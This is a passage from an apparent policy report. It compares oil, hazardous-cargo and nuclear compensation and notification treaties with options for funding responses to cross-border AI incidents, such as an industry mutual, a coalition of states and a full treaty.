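The United States helped to draft both oil treaties but has never joined either. Using spills from 1970 to 1980, a 1983 Coast Guard study compared what American companies would pay under the treaty with what American victims would receive. It estimated that joining would cost the country a net $3.1 million a year, of which only $0.2 million came from the treaty itself. The voluntary scheme, CRISTAL, accounted for the rest and made the treaty look like a worse deal, because American oil companies would have kept paying about 28% of CRISTAL's costs after it stopped compensating for American spills.

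The sums were probably too small to decide the matter. According to the same study, a bad spill in a sensitive American area could cost $200 million to $300 million, and the international fund could pay only about $50 million at the time. Governments agreed in 1984 to raise the limits. Congress had argued since the 1970s over whether a national law should override the laws of coastal states, some of which set no limit on a polluter's liability. The treaties would also have overridden those state laws.

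After the Exxon Valdez spill, the United States passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which let states keep their stricter laws and relied on a national trust fund instead of the international compensation system. The 1984 amendments to that system never took effect, because their conditions in practice required American membership. Governments had to adopt the higher compensation limits again in 1992, with conditions that were easier to meet.

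The United States now attends the IOPC Funds' meetings as an observer, and China has joined the 1992 Fund only for Hong Kong. The Fund can operate without them because it charges companies that receive oil inside member states, and members require an insurance certificate from any tanker entering their ports, whatever flag it flies. Neither requires the consent of the shipowner's government.

### Thirty-one years for hazardous cargo

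In 1996 governments adopted a similar treaty, the HNS Convention, for chemicals, liquefied gas and other hazardous and noxious substances, but it did not take effect. IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018) gives three reasons, and a 2010 protocol dealt with each.

- States would have had to report every drum and container of hazardous goods that their companies received. Under the protocol only bulk cargo counts towards contributions. The fund still covers damage from packaged goods, and in return the shipowner's limit for them is 15% higher.
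- For liquefied natural gas, the original text charged the cargo's legal owner, who might be in a country outside the treaty. The protocol charges the receiver, unless the owner agrees to pay.
- States were not reporting their cargo at all. A state now has to report in order to join, and one that stops reporting is suspended.

Joining first also had a disadvantage, because the earliest members would share the whole cost of an accident. Suppose the fund had to raise $100 million from its general account. The eight states that had joined by February 2026 reported 22 million tonnes of contributing cargo, so their companies would have paid about $4.50 a tonne. Oil companies in the 1992 Fund, with 1,445 million tonnes, would raise the same sum at 7 cents a tonne.

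Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden dealt with this by joining together in April 2026. The IOPC Funds say the four states had planned this to share the costs more fairly. The twelve members then reported 49.5 million tonnes, which passed the threshold of 40 million and lowers the price in the example to about $2. IMO (2026) announced that the convention would enter into force on 29 November 2027. Finland became the thirteenth member in June, according to the IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026), and the new fund will share a director and an office with the oil funds.

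The shipowner and the fund together will pay up to SDR 250 million, about $360 million, for an accident. A claimant need only show a reasonable probability that the damage came from a ship, even if nobody can identify which one. This is a less strict version of the class test that Israel had to pass, and a good model for AI incidents, where proof is harder to obtain.

### Five months after Chernobyl

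A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced it only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One obliges a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could matter to them, giving its time, place and nature. The other sets out how states ask for help and on what terms they get it.

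The drafters worked fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, though few governments had acted on them. Each treaty needed only three states to join before it took effect. The Soviet Union, the United States and China joined, and the five recognised nuclear-armed states also said they would report weapons accidents, although the text did not require it.

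Neither treaty sets out who pays the victims. The Soviet Union paid no compensation to other countries for the fallout. Governments linked the two existing systems of nuclear liability in 1988. In 1997 they adopted another convention to provide more compensation money, but it took effect only in 2015.

| Arrangement | Agreed | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification | September 1986 | October 1986 | 1 month |
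| Nuclear assistance | September 1986 | February 1987 | 5 months |
| TOVALOP | January 1969 | October 1969 | 9 months |
| Civil Liability Convention | November 1969 | June 1975 | 5½ years |
| First international oil fund | December 1971 | October 1978 | 7 years |
| HNS Convention | May 1996 | November 2027 | 31½ years |

Treaties that promised warning and help came into force much sooner than treaties that promised payment. Fear sped up the nuclear treaties, but the oil treaties also followed a disaster and still took years to come into force.

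### The X-Press Pearl

In 2021 Sri Lanka suffered a shipping accident that no fund covered. On 20 May a fire broke out on the X-Press Pearl, a Singapore-flagged container ship lying off Colombo. A container of nitric acid had been leaking during the voyage, and ports in Qatar and India had declined to unload it. The ship burned for nearly two weeks and sank, releasing about 1,680 tonnes of plastic pellets. The government closed a long stretch of coast to fishing.

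Sri Lanka belongs to the 1992 Fund, but the Fund covers persistent oil from tankers, and this was a container ship carrying chemicals and plastic. The ship's owners were known, solvent and insured, so the case should have been easier than Tobago's.

The two sides went to different courts instead. Sri Lanka sued in Singapore in April 2023, and that July a London court let the owners limit their liability to about £19 million. In July 2025 Sri Lanka's Supreme Court ordered the shipping group to pay $1 billion, and in September the group's chief executive said it would not pay. He said the group had spent about $170 million on the wreck, the clean-up and the fishermen. More than four years after the fire, the ship's captain still could not leave Sri Lanka.

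Under the HNS Convention, the owner of a ship of this size (about 31,600 gross tons) carrying packaged goods would have had its liability limited to roughly SDR 63 million, or $90 million, and the fund could have raised the total to $360 million. Lawyers would still have had grounds for dispute, because the pellets did not count as dangerous goods and Sri Lanka would have had to argue that the acid caused the fire and the fire caused the pollution. But claimants would have had one place to apply and one published limit on compensation.

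### Ships outside the system

The shadow fleet of tankers that carry sanctioned oil strains the 1992 Fund without contributing to it. Comité Maritime International reports that some of these tankers turn off their tracking signals or broadcast false positions. If a shadow fleet tanker of 60,000 gross tons spilled its cargo in a member state and its owner paid nothing, oil receivers would have to pay the owner's share, up to SDR 39 million (about $56 million), on top of their own.

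Even when a ship has a genuine insurer, banks may refuse to handle the insurer's payments because of sanctions. The Fund's Director has repeatedly warned members about this. Russia, whose oil many of these ships carry, is a member and blames the sanctions for the trouble.

Insurance certificates do not always ensure payment. In December 2024 the container ship Amnah sank at a dock near Istanbul. The harbour master had checked the ship's insurance on the insurer's own website, but the company, based in Chile, then denied that the policy existed and paid nothing. Türkiye now requires insurers of foreign ships to register and to show their reinsurance and credit rating. It also asked other members of the Fund to share lists of reputable insurers. Several objected that the lists would go out of date or make undeserving firms look respectable.

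The same is likely in any AI scheme that relies on proof of insurance. A certificate from an unknown insurer is worth little unless someone has checked that the insurer can pay.

### Why liability for AI is hard to agree

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares AI with vaccines, financial crises and nuclear power. Tran is pessimistic about a treaty on cross-border liability, because governments would first have to define an insurable AI incident and set levels of cover. Tran points out that the Paris Convention on nuclear liability requires at least €700 million of operator insurance and €500 million of national cover, amounts that poorer countries could not match. The Vienna Convention lets each state set its own ceiling, but then victims get different amounts depending on where the accident happened.

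Choosing whom to charge is also a problem. A nuclear plant has one operator with a great deal of capital. By contrast, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can reach the company, but it may have no money, and the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran thinks picking a single responsible party in such a chain may be close to infeasible.

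Using public money raises a question of fairness, because AI is mostly a commercial business and taxpayers would be covering private companies' losses. Rivalry between the United States and China is another obstacle, since each has reasons to keep its systems secret, protect its own companies and leave damage abroad for others to deal with.

Tran's paper is conceptual and deliberately proposes no design, so it does not test whether a narrower agreement would meet the same resistance. Most of the difficulties it identifies concern who ultimately pays. A state can warn its neighbours, preserve logs and send engineers without resolving them. The nuclear treaties took this approach at a tense time in the Cold War. Tran also allows that a fast-moving crisis may briefly give rivals a reason to cooperate, so it helps to have a draft ready, as the IAEA did.

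### Rivals, secrets and open models

A treaty should not depend on one country joining, as the 1984 oil amendments did. An AI arrangement that required both Washington and Beijing to join might never start. It would be better to let a few states begin and others join later.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to joining if members have to disclose little. A nuclear accident notice covers what happened, where, and what radioactive material is drifting towards neighbouring countries, but not the reactor's design. An AI notice could list the systems affected, the network addresses and stolen credentials in use, and whether the agent is still running. A developer could supply this without revealing how it trained the model. Governments would still withhold information if the agent were their own, and a treaty is unlikely to change that.

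Openly released models have no vendor to charge, but the fund could treat them as the HNS Convention treats packaged goods. It would pay for harm from downloaded models although nobody contributes for them, and the other contributors would pay slightly more. They would accept this only while such harm was a modest share of the total. If most incidents came to involve downloaded models, the companies that host computing would also have to contribute.

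Countries that suffer harm but host no developers have a strong reason to join but little to contribute. The oil funds accept such members, who pay almost nothing, and there seems to be little objection because big importers such as Japan and Italy also have long coasts to protect. Similarly, the United States has the leading AI developers but also many potential victims. It could decide, as it did for oil, that a national fund would serve those victims better than an international one.

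### Openings in 2027

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law.

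The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most. It would presumably be a political declaration without funding. Such declarations have a mixed record. China signed the one from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but Britain and the United States declined.

The promise to disclose incidents is the useful part for responders. Officials could add a contact point in each country that can be reached at night, a duty to warn affected states even before anyone knows whose system is involved, and the default rule on costs from the oil treaties. None of these additions requires a government to admit responsibility. Officials could also bring the same text to countries outside the G20 through the United Nations dialogue on AI governance, which is due to meet in New York in 2027.

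### Three places to start

An industry mutual would be the quickest to set up. The Frontier Model Forum, where the leading Western developers already share safety information, could host it. Members would promise to search their logs on request and to pay response costs, up to a limit, when a member's model was probably involved. TOVALOP, the tanker owners' oil spill agreement, took effect once owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. An AI mutual would need a stricter rule, such as five companies with 80% of revenue between them, because OpenAI alone earned about half of the revenue assumed in the levy example. The mutual would collect $27 million a year.

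An industry contract would have the same weaknesses as CRISTAL. Members could write narrow terms and leave, and victims would have no right to sue on the contract. It also would not cover agents that run on non-members' models, and it might lead governments to think they need do nothing more. The companies would have to satisfy competition authorities that they were not using it to coordinate their business.

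A coalition of willing states could cover any incident that harms a member, including one caused by a downloaded model or by an AI agent whose operator is never found. Twelve governments could fund a $54 million reserve by contributing $4.5 million each. They could also agree in advance on contact points, approved responders and who repays whom. The North Sea states' Bonn Agreement is a modest version of this arrangement for oil pollution.

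The coalition would have trouble reaching companies abroad. The logs it needs would mostly be in the United States, and the US government could see a levy on American developers as a digital services tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Paying from government budgets at first would avoid that dispute.

A full treaty would have the widest reach but take the longest. The High Seas Treaty on ocean life, a fairly hopeful recent example, opened for signature in September 2023 and entered into force in January 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. Governments had discussed the subject for nearly twenty years before it opened for signature. A treaty limited to warnings and assistance could be in force by the end of 2028 if governments strongly wanted it, but one that promised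 compensation would almost certainly not be.

| Starting point | Likely cover by the end of 2028 | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | Log searches and response costs for incidents involving members' hosted models | Downloaded models, non-members, any right to compensation |
| Coalition of states | Early response costs for any suspected AI incident in a member state | Large losses; power over vendors and operators abroad |
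| Full treaty | At best, duties to warn, preserve evidence and assist | Response money and compensation |

The coalition looks like the best place to start, because only it would pay when nobody can be identified as responsible. It would work better alongside a mutual, since the companies hold the logs. To encourage companies to join the mutual, the coalition could ask any company that sells AI agents to its members' hospitals and ministries to show proof of membership, as some ports did with TOVALOP certificates. Countries hosting no developer could join the coalition for a token fee. If states joined in groups, as four did for hazardous cargo, no government would have to pay for the first big incident almost alone.
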